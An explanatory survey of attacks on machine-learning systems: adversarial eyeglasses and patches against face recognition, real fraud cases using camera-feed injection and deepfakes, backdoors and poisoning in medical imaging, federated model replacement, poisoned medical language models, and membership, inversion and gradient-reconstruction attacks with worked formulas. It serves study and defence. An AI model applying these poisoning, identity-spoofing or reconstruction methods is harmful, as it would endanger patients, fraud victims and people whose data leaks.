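The last column counts a photograph only if the network's confidence in the target exceeded 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger one. This column is the better guide to an identity check, which also accepts a face only above some threshold. These thresholds lower the average success rate over the six pairings from 68% to 54%, and two pairings fail completely. At 0.90, the larger network still accepted 0.4% of ordinary false matches, but a threshold high enough to exclude them all would have cut correct acceptances from 92% to 41%.

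Each percentage is a share of the photographs from one session with one pairing. The percentages measure how reliably one pair of glasses works on one face, and three wearers are too few to show what share of attackers would succeed. The 24-year-old man needed larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, to fool the smaller network. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him.

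Both networks chose among people in their training data, and the researchers had the weights. Against a system that compares vectors, an attacker would look for a pattern that brings his own vector within τ of the victim's. The same kind of gradient calculation applies, but the experiment did not test this attack. It also did not include a liveness check, though one would probably not have helped much, since the wearer is a live person who can blink on request.

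Sharif and colleagues also ran a smaller black-box experiment. They trained Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, on the same ten people and used only the three names and scores it returned for each picture. All four attempted impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, with an average of 25 to 134 queries, so a limit on queries may offer little protection. The researchers drew the glasses into the images digitally and did not print them, so the experiment does not show that the glasses would have worked in front of a camera.

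In a follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues reported stronger eyeglass attacks. Other researchers have since used the eyeglasses as a standard robustness test, for example in *FACESEC* (2021).

### MITRE's test of a commercial service

MITRE's red team tried a similar attack on a commercial face-identification service. According to *Case Studies Page*, an early version of the catalogue that became ATLAS, the team used a valid account to find out which people the service could recognise. It then built a substitute model from open data and used it to optimise a patch for many viewing conditions. When the team submitted images containing the patch, the service identified the face as the person the team had chosen.

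This was a field test. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the current ATLAS record, also classes it as an exercise rather than a real incident. The published account doesn't name the vendor or give a success rate or number of attempts. It shows that a patch built on a substitute model can transfer to a commercial face service, but not how often the attack succeeds.

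The images also reached the service through its API, and the account mentions no liveness check. A bank's app would have added further obstacles.

### The tax-invoice fraud in Shanghai

In a leaflet on ATLAS, MITRE (2023) cites a criminal case as proof that attacks on AI systems already happen. The leaflet reports "losses of over $77 million" from an adversarial attack on a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. Press reports identify the country as China and support much of the story, but not MITRE's description of the money as losses.

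*Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a South China Morning Post article drawing on a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, reports that two people surnamed Wu and Zhou used the platform to register a shell company and issue false tax invoices to clients. The pair had been active since 2018, and prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district announced in January 2021 that they had prosecuted them.

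The suspects bought high-resolution photographs and identity data on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect explained that they then used a specially prepared phone. When the platform asked for a live picture, the phone's camera did not start and the platform received the video instead, a technique called camera-feed injection.

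*虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report on a press conference by the Hongkou prosecutors, apparently describes the same case. According to the report, the people who made the videos for the invoice fraudsters also helped other customers get past face checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. This suggests that they defeated face checks for hire and that tax fraud was one use of the service. The courts held them criminally liable for infringing personal information. The report gives no names or sentences, so it does not show whether Wu and Zhou made the videos, issued the invoices or did both.

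According to the South China Morning Post, the false invoices totaled 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). Later accounts described this total as money gained or lost. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the pair allegedly netted that amount, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that reproduces MITRE's summary, states that they fraudulently collected $77 million. If a client uses a false invoice for one million yuan to claim a nonexistent expense, the state loses the tax on that million, and the seller of the invoice earns a fee. Both amounts are normally far below the invoice's face value. The actual loss is unknown, but it was probably much smaller than $77 million.

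The machine learning was mainly on the platform's side. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, describes the verification service as based on machine learning. The offenders did not need machine learning to replace the camera's signal. They may have used it to animate the photographs, but the accounts call their tool only an app or software.

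AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", which is misleading. Nobody computed a perturbation, and the matching probably worked as intended, as with a printed photograph held up to a camera. The platform failed because it treated the video as a live camera feed and accepted the artificial movements as signs of life.

### A market in faces

In other Chinese cases, the materials were cheap. *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* (颜, 闫 and 陈, 2020) reports that journalists from the Xinhua news agency found a seller offering 20,000 sets of face photographs for half a yuan each. Sellers also offered tools and lessons for animating the photographs. In April 2021, police in Hefei arrested a gang that turned photographs into videos of moving faces, which customers used to register phone cards, among other things. A suspect said each video cost 2 to 10 yuan, or roughly 30 cents to $1.50, according to 新华视点's *一段段逼真的视频竟是伪造的……*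 (2022).

China's Supreme People's Court has published a case with firmer details, because it ended in convictions. In 2021, a man named Xu bought images of about 130 people and software for getting past face checks, and used them to unblock online gaming accounts. He also rented out the software and resold the images. Another man, Li, used the software to restore access to blocked social media accounts. *Personal data breach made criminal offense* (Cao, 2025) reports that Xu earned 6,000 yuan ($835) and received nine months in prison, while Li made 30,000 yuan and received six months. These sums are far smaller than those in the invoice fraud and may be more typical of the trade.

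### Fraud cases from 2024 to 2026

In 2026, police in the Indian city of Ahmedabad arrested a gang accused of taking over people's accounts in Aadhaar, the national identity system. The suspects allegedly used Google's Gemini and Meta AI to turn photographs from social media into videos of blinking faces. According to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*, they played the videos on screens in front of the official verification equipment, a method known as a presentation attack. Once past the check, they replaced the victim's registered phone number with their own. They then received the victim's one-time passwords, opened bank accounts and took out loans.

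The case came to light when a businessman stopped receiving passwords from his bank for nearly two days. Police first arrested four men, then three more. NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* describes the last three as a data broker, a student who made the videos and a man who laundered the money. The loans were usually between 25,000 and 50,000 rupees, a few hundred dollars each. Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports that investigators estimated the gang took in 1 to 1.5 million rupees a year.

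The gang also had inside help. Republic World's *Google Gemini Misused in AI Deepfake Loan Scam* reports that one of the accused worked at a service centre with access to Aadhaar systems, and Techlusive adds that some equipment operators changed records for a commission. An honest operator would have noticed that the camera was pointed at a screen instead of the customer. The case is therefore evidence that the automatic check accepted a video, but not that the video would have worked without inside help. The reports cover arrests and accusations, not convictions.

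In August 2026, police in Spain reported the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly posed as more than 30 people in video calls with a company that issues electronic signatures. Software replaced his face live with the face on a forged identity card, and coloured lamps imitated the shimmer of the card's security features. During one call, the face swap failed briefly and his real face appeared. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports 38 attempts, but police have not said how many succeeded. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) classes the case as camera injection, which fits because the software altered the picture before it reached the company.

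Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that the security company Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to pass one financial institution's liveness checks with injected deepfakes between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day. Group-IB sells fraud protection, and its figure counts attempts rather than successes or offenders, so one group with an automated tool could account for most of them.

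Another vendor, iProov, which sells protection against such attempts, has shown that they can work. Its red team used face-swap tools and virtual camera software to complete an identity check under a false name. The demonstration took place in a test environment (Mitchell, 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*), and ATLAS published the case in December 2025.

In the largest recent deepfake fraud, US prosecutors accuse three men of working with accomplices to steal about $129 million from businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. They allegedly imitated chief executives' voices, and sometimes faces, in calls to accounting staff, then had someone posing as a lawyer confirm the payment. As Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* (2026) points out, they did not have to defeat any biometric system. The scheme deceived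 employees, so it was not an attack on a machine-learning model, although counts of "deepfake fraud" may include it.

### Why offenders did not print eyeglasses

None of these frauds used a pattern optimised to make a model err, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that real attackers prefer simple methods. Printed eyeglass frames cost 22 cents a pair and an animated photograph cost about as much or more, so price alone does not explain why offenders chose the simpler methods. The frames also required access to the model and hours of computation for each pairing of wearer and target, and a third of the pairings still failed once the system applied a threshold. An offender with a working injection method needs only a new photograph for each new victim.

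More accurate matching alone would not have stopped the Shanghai fraud, because the offenders also benefited from accurate matching. A better network is harder to fool with eyeglasses, but it recognises the victim's face in a prepared video at least as well as before.

Criminal cases are weaker evidence about dodging than about impersonation, because dodging attacks could occur without ever reaching a court. Impersonation leaves a victim who may complain, as the businessman in Ahmedabad did. Someone who evades a surveillance camera leaves no match to investigate and can blame any recognition failure on chance. Sharif and colleagues considered this deniability one of the advantages of using eyeglasses for such attacks.

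Offenders use machine learning for live face swapping, to produce a convincing face rather than to search for errors in the matching. They can rent the software ready-made. Group-IB found prices of $1,000 to $10,000 for such software, including Haotian AI. A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* tested Haotian AI in a video call and saw his own face on another person's body, down to the bags under his eyes.

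Face-swapping software generates a new face in every frame, unlike software that animates a photograph, and the attack works only if the matching software accepts that face as the victim's. In examples from Schuckers's laboratory, one face-swapping app's output matched the target person in every frame, while another's looked convincing at a glance but matched in none.

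## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Poisoning corrupts a model's training, whereas the attacks on scans, road scenes and face checks leave the model as its developer built it. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines poisoning by the loss of overall accuracy it causes. Someone who puts false labels on thousands of chest X-rays can make a model miss pneumonia in all kinds of patients. The developer will probably notice, because developers usually test a model before release on images left out of its training, and a poor score would reveal the damage.

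Shen and colleagues made a model misclassify a single chosen class 99% of the time by poisoning 10% of its training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) point out in *BadNets* that an ordinary test set would reveal this attack too. With their own attack, a backdoor, the model passes the test because it errs only when the trigger is present.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Gu and colleagues added the trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the enlarged set. They left the network's design unchanged, because a customer who had specified the design would notice an extra part. With handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in normal images. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points,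 and the network gave the false label to at least 99.9% of the digits with the trigger.

A hypothetical example shows why the test misses the backdoor. A developer has 10,000 chest X-rays. An attacker takes 100 that show pneumonia, adds a small white square to one corner of each, and changes their labels to "healthy".

| Training images | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, no square | 4,900 | Pneumonia |
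| Healthy, no square | 5,000 | Healthy |
| Pneumonia, with square | 100 | Healthy |

A model that reads the lungs perfectly gets the last row wrong and reaches a training accuracy of 99%. Training pushes the model to remove the remaining errors, which it can do by also learning to answer "healthy" whenever the square is present. This second rule causes no errors on the other 9,900 images because none of them has a square. It is also easier to learn than the signs of pneumonia because the square always looks the same.

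The developer then tests the model on 2,000 new X-rays. None has a square, so the second rule never applies. If an unpoisoned model reads 1,800 of them correctly, the backdoored one will also read about 1,800 correctly, and a larger clean test set would not expose the backdoor. Taking the test images from the poisoned collection would not expose it either. About 1% of those images would have the square, but they would also have the false label, so the developer would count the model's wrong answers as correct.

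Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested a backdoor attack on 4,708 chest X-rays, using a white square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger. With 1% of the training images altered, about 47, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.9% of test images from other classes once the square was added, compared with 2.9% for an unpoisoned model. Accuracy on clean images was 86.9% with the backdoor and 86.6% without it. Altering 10% raised the success rate to 100%, but average clean accuracy fell to 75.6% and varied widely between runs, so an attacker who poisons too many images risks discovery. The images measured only 28 by 28 pixels, far too small for diagnosis, and the square covered just over 1% of each.

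### Road signs and retraining

Gu and colleagues also put a backdoor into a detector of American road signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. When a stop sign had a sticker, the detector labelled it as a speed-limit sign 90% to 94% of the time. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned detector. In the version with the bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, which a developer might have noticed by checking each type of sign separately.

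The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested this on a single photograph, without a car. The stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues needed an optimised pattern to exploit weaknesses in a model trained on clean data. An attacker who plants a backdoor can instead choose almost any mark and train the model to respond to it.

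Many developers save time by downloading a trained network and retraining only its last layers, so Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this. They retrained the backdoored network, originally trained on American signs, on clean Swedish signs. With the trigger present, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. When they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of 20 before retraining, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%. Accuracy without the trigger was then 68.3%, about four points below that of the network without the backdoor. The backdoor therefore survived in weakened form, raising the error rate when the trigger was present. Medical classifiers often start from downloaded networks too, as all three did in the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues.

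### Backdoors in medical models

*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) attacked a classifier for 14 chest diseases, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. Two later studies attacked medical foundation models that work with images and text. These models turn an X-ray and a set of phrases, such as "pneumonia", into vectors and choose the phrase whose vector is most similar to the X-ray's. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attacked MedCLIP, and *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) attacked MedCLIP and three others. The table shows selected results. Clean scores are accuracies unless marked otherwise.

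| Study and task | Trigger | Training images altered | Clean score without backdoor | Clean score with backdoor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues, 14 chest diseases | Black square | 40% | AUROC 0.846 | AUROC 0.851 | 99.8% |
| Jin and colleagues, COVID-19 | White square | 0.05% to 5% | Not given | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Jin and colleagues, pneumonia | Black square | 0.05% to 5% | Not given | 70.6% | 63.2% |
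| Hanif and colleagues, COVID-19 | Patch and faint noise | 5% | 82.2% | 80.5% | 99.4% |
| Hanif and colleagues, MIMIC chest X-rays | Patch and faint noise | 5% | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |

The 99.8% success rate in the first row comes from the best round of training, and the rate in the worst round was 67%. Nwadike and colleagues assume the attacker can't see or control the training, so he couldn't make the developer stop at a favourable round. They also altered 40% of the training images, which only someone who compiles or distributes the dataset could plausibly do. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of backdoor triggers in image classification, poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training images, partly because larger shares can be unrealistic. Tamang's result suggests that 40% was far more than the attack needed.

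MedCLIP's method of pairing images with text multiplies the effect of false labels. Few medical collections contain both images and reports, so its developers paired each image with any text that had the same label. One mislabelled X-ray is therefore paired with many wrong texts. The attack was much weaker when the model trained on one image at a time and reached nearly full strength with groups of four, which supports this explanation.

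Jin and colleagues give the share of poisoned data as 0.05% in their abstract, 0.5% for some of the results and 5% in the conclusion, so it is unclear how little the attack needs. The black square trigger did poorly on the pneumonia images. A less visible trigger, which blends the coarse light and dark patterns of another picture into the image, succeeded on them at least 99% of the time.

Hanif and colleagues put the backdoor into a prompt and left all the foundation model's weights unchanged. A prompt here is a short series of learned numbers that adapts the model to a new task. In their scenario, a hospital sends a few images to a service provider and gets back a prompt made for its needs. If the hospital compared its copy of the model with the publisher's, it would find no difference, because only the prompt is corrupt. *BAPLe++* (2026) argues that this way of adapting models makes medical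 foundation models particularly vulnerable.

The attack also worked on slides of colon tissue, where poisoning eight of 288 images gave a success rate above 90%. Hanif and colleagues describe their poisoning rate as 5%, but eight of 288 is 2.8%. Accuracy on clean images held up on most of the chest X-ray tasks but fell by 11 points with MedCLIP on the MIMIC images. A hospital might have noticed the drop if it had an unpoisoned prompt for comparison.

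Their success rates also have a different baseline from Tamang's. Hanif and colleagues made each class the target in turn, counted every test image that received the target's label, and averaged the results. A trigger with no effect would score 50% on a two-class task, because the model gives every image one label or the other. The 99.4% in the table should therefore be compared with 50%, not zero. The older BadNets trigger had hardly any effect on the COVID-19 task, scoring 51% with the same model and prompt method.

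The best-known backdoor for skin images is FIBA, by Feng and colleagues, which changes an image's frequencies instead of adding a patch. According to Tamang, Feng's team tested it on skin lesions, kidney tumours and endoscopy images. When Hanif and colleagues used FIBA for comparison on chest X-rays, its success rate ranged from 29% to 93%. But they had only 32 training images per class, which makes an attack that alters training data harder.

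### Getting the trigger into the patient's scan

A poisoner also has to get the trigger into an image at the time of diagnosis. Adding faint noise or altering frequencies requires access to the image file, and someone with that access could erase the tumour directly, as CT-GAN does, and deceive the radiologist as well as the model. The backdoor's advantage is that the same small change works on every scan.

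An attacker might be able to add a visible trigger without access to the image file. *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) notes that artefacts from the sensor or from preparing the image could act as triggers, intentionally or not. Jin and colleagues add that many medical images already contain marks that look like triggers. An attacker could hide a trigger among these marks, but one that resembled a common mark would also set off the backdoor in images of patients he wasn't targeting, and the extra errors might expose it.

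*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which a patient's demographic group acts as the trigger. An insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a million training images, and the model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups. The attacker needs no further access, and the errors resemble known inequalities in care. BadNets is hard to detect mainly because its trigger is absent from ordinary test sets, but the patients affected by this attack do appear in them, so a developer who measured accuracy separately for each group could find the fault.

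### Hospitals that train a shared model

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their scans. Each trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the changes in the weights, called an update, to a central server (updates can still leak patient data). The server averages the updates:

w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.

Here w stands for the current weights, Δ₁ to Δₙ for the updates and n for the number of hospitals. With 50 hospitals, each update counts for only 2%. But every hospital computes its own update, and the server cannot check it against the scans. Suppose one hospital has trained a backdoored model with weights w*. It can send

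Δ = 50 × (w* − w),

and after the division by 50, its contribution moves the shared model all the way to w*. The honest updates then shift the result only a little if training has nearly finished and they are small. *CARVY-FL* (2026) calls this model replacement and treats its combination with a backdoor as the main threat to federated learning. An update 50 times the expected size is conspicuous, however, so a careful attacker would send smaller ones over many rounds.

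*Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (2023) describes how a malicious participant could use false samples or labels to make the shared model overlook one type of tumour, and then deceive any hospital or insurer that uses the model. The 2022 study of federated image synthesis demonstrates an attack of this kind, in which participants add triggers to their own training images, but it targets a GAN that produces medical images rather than a diagnostic model. Abtahi and colleagues cite a simulation with one malicious participant among honest ones, in which 250 poisoned samples gave a success rate of at least 60%, but it used language models.

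The access attackers are assumed to have is more realistic here than in most poisoning studies, because the design deliberately gives each participant control over its own data and updates. *CARVY-FL* distinguishes between attackers who add fake participants and those who take over real ones. Hospitals in a medical project normally know their partners, so a break-in or a dishonest employee at one of them seems more likely than a fake hospital.

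### False medical text

The best-known healthcare example outside imaging is a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber, Yang and colleagues, who planted false medical information in a popular collection of training text for large language models. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the model's answers. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government site, describes the experiment as a simulation, so it did not involve a model in clinical use.

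This attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the affected topic may get a false answer. The model can still do well in general tests, because a benchmark catches a planted falsehood only if one of its questions touches on it. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press account of the study, therefore calls for checks beyond conventional benchmarks. Attackers can also easily get the access they need, because developers collect much of their text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

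### Public data and downloaded models

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls the poisoning of huge datasets collected from the web "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", partly because they are fragmented and some of their sources are short-lived. This risk applies to models trained on images and text from the open web. A hospital's published X-ray collection is harder to poison, because an outsider would have to corrupt the publisher's files, contribute false images or distribute an altered copy.

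A more direct attack is to download a genuine model, add a backdoor and upload the altered version to a public site such as Hugging Face. Jin and colleagues consider models most exposed at this stage, when third parties adapt them and share the results. The attacker controls the whole training process, but the difficult part is persuading a hospital or developer to use the altered model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often build on shared language models. The attacker may not need to retrain the model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a language model's weights, without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks.

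Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model, regardless of the size of its training set. The worked example makes this partly plausible. If the developer added 90,000 clean X-rays, none would have the square, so none would teach the model to ignore it. But the 100 poisoned images would then make up only 0.1% of the training set, and the model would gain less by learning the second rule. The review's evidence on convolutional networks also comes largely from everyday photographs, with only some medical images, so the claim is less certain for hospital scans.

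All the experiments in these studies are laboratory demonstrations, and none of the studies documents the poisoning of a model in clinical use. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as "not documented incidents" and base their estimate that detection would often take 6 to 12 months on expert judgement. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests and a tumour it misses looks like any other diagnostic error.

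## Recovering patient images and models from trained systems

A model can reveal information about the patients whose scans it was trained on, even if nobody has poisoned it or manipulated its inputs. An attacker can look for this information in the model's weights, its outputs, or the updates that hospitals send while training a shared model. Attackers can also copy the model.

| Attack | The attacker's question | What a success gives him |
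|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this patient's scan in the training set? | A probability |
| Model inversion | What does a typical member of this class look like, or which attribute of this patient is missing? | An estimate |
| Reconstruction | Which images did the model train on? | A real training image, blurred or exact |
| Model theft | How does the model answer? | A working copy of the model |

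The names overlap in the literature. For example, *Federated learning for medical imaging radiology*, a review, uses "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct images.

### Membership inference

A model is often more confident about images it was trained on than about new ones. The gap is largest when the model has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of its training images that do not hold for other patients. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) traces the standard attack that exploits this gap to Shokri and colleagues (2017). The attacker trains several "shadow" models on his own data, so he knows which records each one was trained on. He then trains a classifier to predict from a model's confidence scores whether a record was in its training data, and applies it to the target model's output for the patient's scan.

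In this form of the attack, the attacker must already have the patient's scan. The attack reveals that the patient belongs to a particular dataset, rather than what the scan shows. That may reveal where the patient was treated, or the patient's diagnosis if the dataset covers only one disease.

The test's result is also uncertain. Suppose the test is right for 60% of members and 60% of non-members. If half of the people tested are members, a positive result raises the probability of membership from 50% to 60%. If only one in 100 is a member, the probability rises from 1% to 1.5%.

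*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model trained on health records rather than images. Training-set members scored slightly higher than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper adds that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the records carry no names. But a negative result covers only the attack tried, and work from 2022 found that the standard shadow-model attack substantially underestimates leakage.

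A positive result can also mislead, because an image generator may reproduce a simple scan well whether or not it trained on that scan. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to correct for this by taking each image's difficulty into account. A classifier can also separate training images from other images by appearance alone if the two sets come from different hospitals. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) therefore measures how much of the separation comes from such differences.

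### Model inversion of genes and faces

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, based on a patient's genes, background and medical history. The model was trained on data from 2,644 patients. The attacker knows a patient's stable dose and some facts such as age and height, and tries to infer which variant the patient has of a gene that affects the dose.

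The attacker runs the model with each possible variant and compares the recommended dose with the patient's real dose, giving more weight to common variants. If the model recommends 20, 30 and 40 mg a week for three equally common variants, and the patient takes 39 mg, the third variant is the most likely.

The attack guessed the variant correctly in up to 58% of cases, compared with 36% without the model. But it was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training set than for others. Most of the gain therefore came from the biological link between gene and dose, which an attacker can use against any warfarin patient, whether or not their data was in the training set.

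*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes a later attack that recovered faces from face-recognition models. The attacker knows only a person's name and searches for the image that the model matches to that name with the highest confidence. The search can use the same kind of gradient calculation as an adversarial example, but without a limit on how much each pixel changes. For the simplest of three models, online workers used the recovered image to pick the right person from a line-up more than 80% of the time, and the most skilled workers nearly 95%. The other two models gave worse images, though the workers still did much better than guessing.

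The attack produced recognisable people because each class in these models was one person. A class in a diagnostic model, such as "pneumonia", contains thousands of patients, so the same attack would more likely produce a generic picture of the disease. Rounding the confidence scores greatly weakened the attack, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt.

### Reconstructing a scan from a gradient

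The updates that hospitals send in federated learning depend on their scans. In the simplest version, a hospital takes a small batch of images, calculates one gradient and sends it to the server. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, not with each pixel. Anyone who has the current weights w and the hospital's gradient g can search for the image behind it:

1. Start with a random image x′ and a guessed label y′.
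2. Calculate the gradient that this image would have produced.
3. Measure how far it is from the hospital's gradient.
4. Change the pixels of x′ to reduce that distance, and repeat.

As a formula, the search minimises

‖∇_w L(w, x′, y′) − g‖².

For some networks no search is necessary. Take a neuron in the first layer that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant b, called the bias:

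z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Let c be the rate at which the loss changes with z. Raising the weight w₁ slightly changes z in proportion to x₁, so the gradient for w₁ is c·x₁. Raising the bias b changes z by the same amount, so the gradient for b is c. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x₁, and doing the same with the other weights' gradients recovers every other pixel exactly.

Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and c is −0.4. The hospital sends −0.08, −0.28 and −0.20 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the three weight values by −0.4 gives the original pixel values, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5.

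With a second image in the batch, the same calculation returns a mixture of the two. If the second image's pixels are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 and its c is −0.1, the contributions add up to −0.14, −0.29 and −0.29 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. (Averaging over the batch halves all four numbers and leaves their ratios unchanged.) Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives 0.28, 0.58 and 0.58, which is 80% of the first image plus 20% of the second. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the shares in such a mixture always add up to one, and uses this to narrow the search. With 100 images in the batch, each neuron may return a mixture of dozens.

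Many networks use neurons that respond only when z is positive. If a neuron responded to just one image in the batch, the attacker can recover that image exactly. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) follow each recovery by calculating the image's contribution to all the other neurons and subtracting it, which can expose another image. In the example, subtracting the first image leaves −0.06, −0.01, −0.09 and −0.1, and division then gives the second image.

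### Tests with realistic batches

Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging*, tried to reconstruct medical images from federated training. They trained a network on children's chest X-rays with their own software, which adds noise during training and uses secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the hospitals' updates to the server. With these protections in place, a gradient attack recovered no usable images. The network classified X-rays about as well as networks trained locally without the protections. This is good evidence that the protections work against the attacks known in 2021, but attacks have improved since.

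Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered between 94% and 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 everyday photographs by observing training without interfering. A server that tampered with the weights it sent out could recover more than 90% of the images from batches of several hundred. Both results require a network whose first layer connects every neuron to every pixel, and an update based on a single gradient. Common diagnostic networks such as ResNet and DenseNet begin with a convolutional layer, and hospitals often take many training steps before sending an update, so these figures don't apply directly to typical hospital training.

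For other networks, the attacker has to search for the images, and large batches still help protect the hospital's data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked vision transformers in which the participants train only a small set of added weights. It used the gradients for each tile's position in the image. With batches of four, this raised the quality of the images recovered by an existing attack from 12.1 to 21.0 decibels, which reduced the typical pixel error from about 25% of the brightness range to about 9%. The gain was smaller with batches of 16 and 32.

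Batch size, image resolution and the stage of training all affect how much an attack can recover. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that doubling the image resolution hinders a search-based attack more than doubling the batch size does, and that well-trained models leak less. *CENSOR* (2025) likewise found, in a simulation with over a thousand participants, that most attacks succeed only early in training. A hospital that joins at the start with very few scans is therefore the easiest target. Unlike a phone, which may take part only once, a hospital usually stays for the whole training, so a malicious server can attack the same scans over many rounds.

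Hospital projects may still be at risk despite the results from harder settings. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found some network designs resistant and others vulnerable. Its tests mostly used single images, one training step and known labels, which is the best case for an attacker. According to the paper, common medical set-ups, with small convolutional networks and low resolution, resemble the vulnerable designs.

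### Scans memorised by image generators

Hospitals can also train a generator on private scans and publish its synthetic images in place of the originals. This protects patients only if the synthetic images are new. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on four collections of patient images and had each model produce as many images as it had trained on. They then used another network to find copies, including rotated or mirrored ones. The ranges below cover two diffusion programs, except for the X-rays, for which they used one.

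| Collection | Training scans | Training scans memorised | Synthetic images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The last column is higher because a model can copy the same scan several times.

The rates depend on what counts as a copy. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the training scans had a match among real scans held back from training. A generator that had memorised nothing could therefore have a rate of about 5% in the third column. For the coronary and knee scans, the rate could be about 19%, because there were four times as many synthetic images as held-back ones, giving each training scan more chances of a match (1 − 0.95⁴). The measured rates are well above these levels. The detector mostly agreed with a person who labelled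 samples of the pairs by hand, but it flagged as copies between 5% and 15% of the images that this person considered new.

The models therefore did memorise scans, although many of the knee copies kept the overall structure of the original but lost its fine detail. Using larger training sets, smaller models and varied versions of each scan reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it. Hospitals with few scans have the most to gain from synthetic data, but they also face the greatest risk.

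### From an image to a name

A recovered scan is an array of pixels without the DICOM header that holds the patient's name. To harm a particular patient, the attacker usually has to link the scan to that name. *MemControl* (2024) describes how software that recognises whether two images show the same patient can match a memorised scan with one the attacker already has under her name. The attacker then learns whatever the memorised scan shows about her health.

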